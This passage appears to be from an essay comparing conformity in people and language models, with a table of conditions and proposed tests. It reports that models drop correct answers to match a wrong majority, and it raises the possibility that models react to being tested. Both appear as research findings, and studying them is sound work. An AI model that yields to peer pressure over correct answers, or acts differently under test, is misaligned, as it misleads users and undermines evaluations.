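The argument about standing assumes that people conform mainly to protect their standing, and the human evidence for that is mixed. Deutsch and Gerard's students conformed much more when their group could win a prize. But in Bond and Smith's analysis, hiding people's answers from the majority made no significant difference to conformity. In Franzen and Mader's full sample, people with a greater need for approval did not conform more, though there was a small link among women. Models can conform more in front of an audience even though they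 have no standing to lose.

Hu and Qu's experiment gives the argument about text some support, because their small models usually gave up correct answers even when the wrong answer appeared as unsigned lines. But people might also change their answers after reading "The answer is B" six times. The result would show a difference between models and people only if people who read the same lines changed their answers much less often.

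Comparing the conditions that raise or lower conformity in models and people is more informative than comparing average rates. So far, models appear to resemble people in some respects but not in others.

| Condition | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's answer is further from the right one | Less conformity in American studies | Almost no shift towards words with a distant meaning |
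| The majority belongs to another group | Less conformity in American studies | Less conformity in open models |
| One peer gives the correct answer | Errors fall to about a quarter | No clear change in one study, modest falls in another |
| The majority does not learn the answer | No significant difference | Less conformity in four of six models |

In the models tested so far, most of the conformity remained after one dissenting agent was added (third row). A designer who relied on the human result might therefore add one dissenter and wrongly expect most of the conformity to disappear.

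### Tests that could settle the dispute

The case for using human terms would be stronger if people and models responded alike to tasks that neither could recognise. Researchers could write new questions, keep those that people and models get right equally often when answering alone, and then vary the size of the majority, the number of allies and the group labels. If the same changes raised and lowered conformity in both, researchers could at least use the terms to predict how models behave, whatever the cause.

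Bose proposes testing the opposing view by giving an experiment the wrong name. If a model facing a group that unanimously gives a wrong answer starts to conform when the prompt calls the task a conformity study, but not when it calls it an anchoring study, the model is following the label. If any mention of a psychology experiment makes it conform, the model may be responding to being tested.

Another test would ask the model for its answer again in private. Bond and Smith describe the psychologist Serge Moscovici's theory that majorities often change what people say in public but not what they believe. An experimenter could let a model yield to its peers, then tell it in the same conversation that they will not see its next answer. It would fit Moscovici's theory if the model went back to its first answer, while keeping the peers' answer would suggest that the model had treated their answer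 as evidence. The test would need a control group that gets the second question without the promise of privacy.
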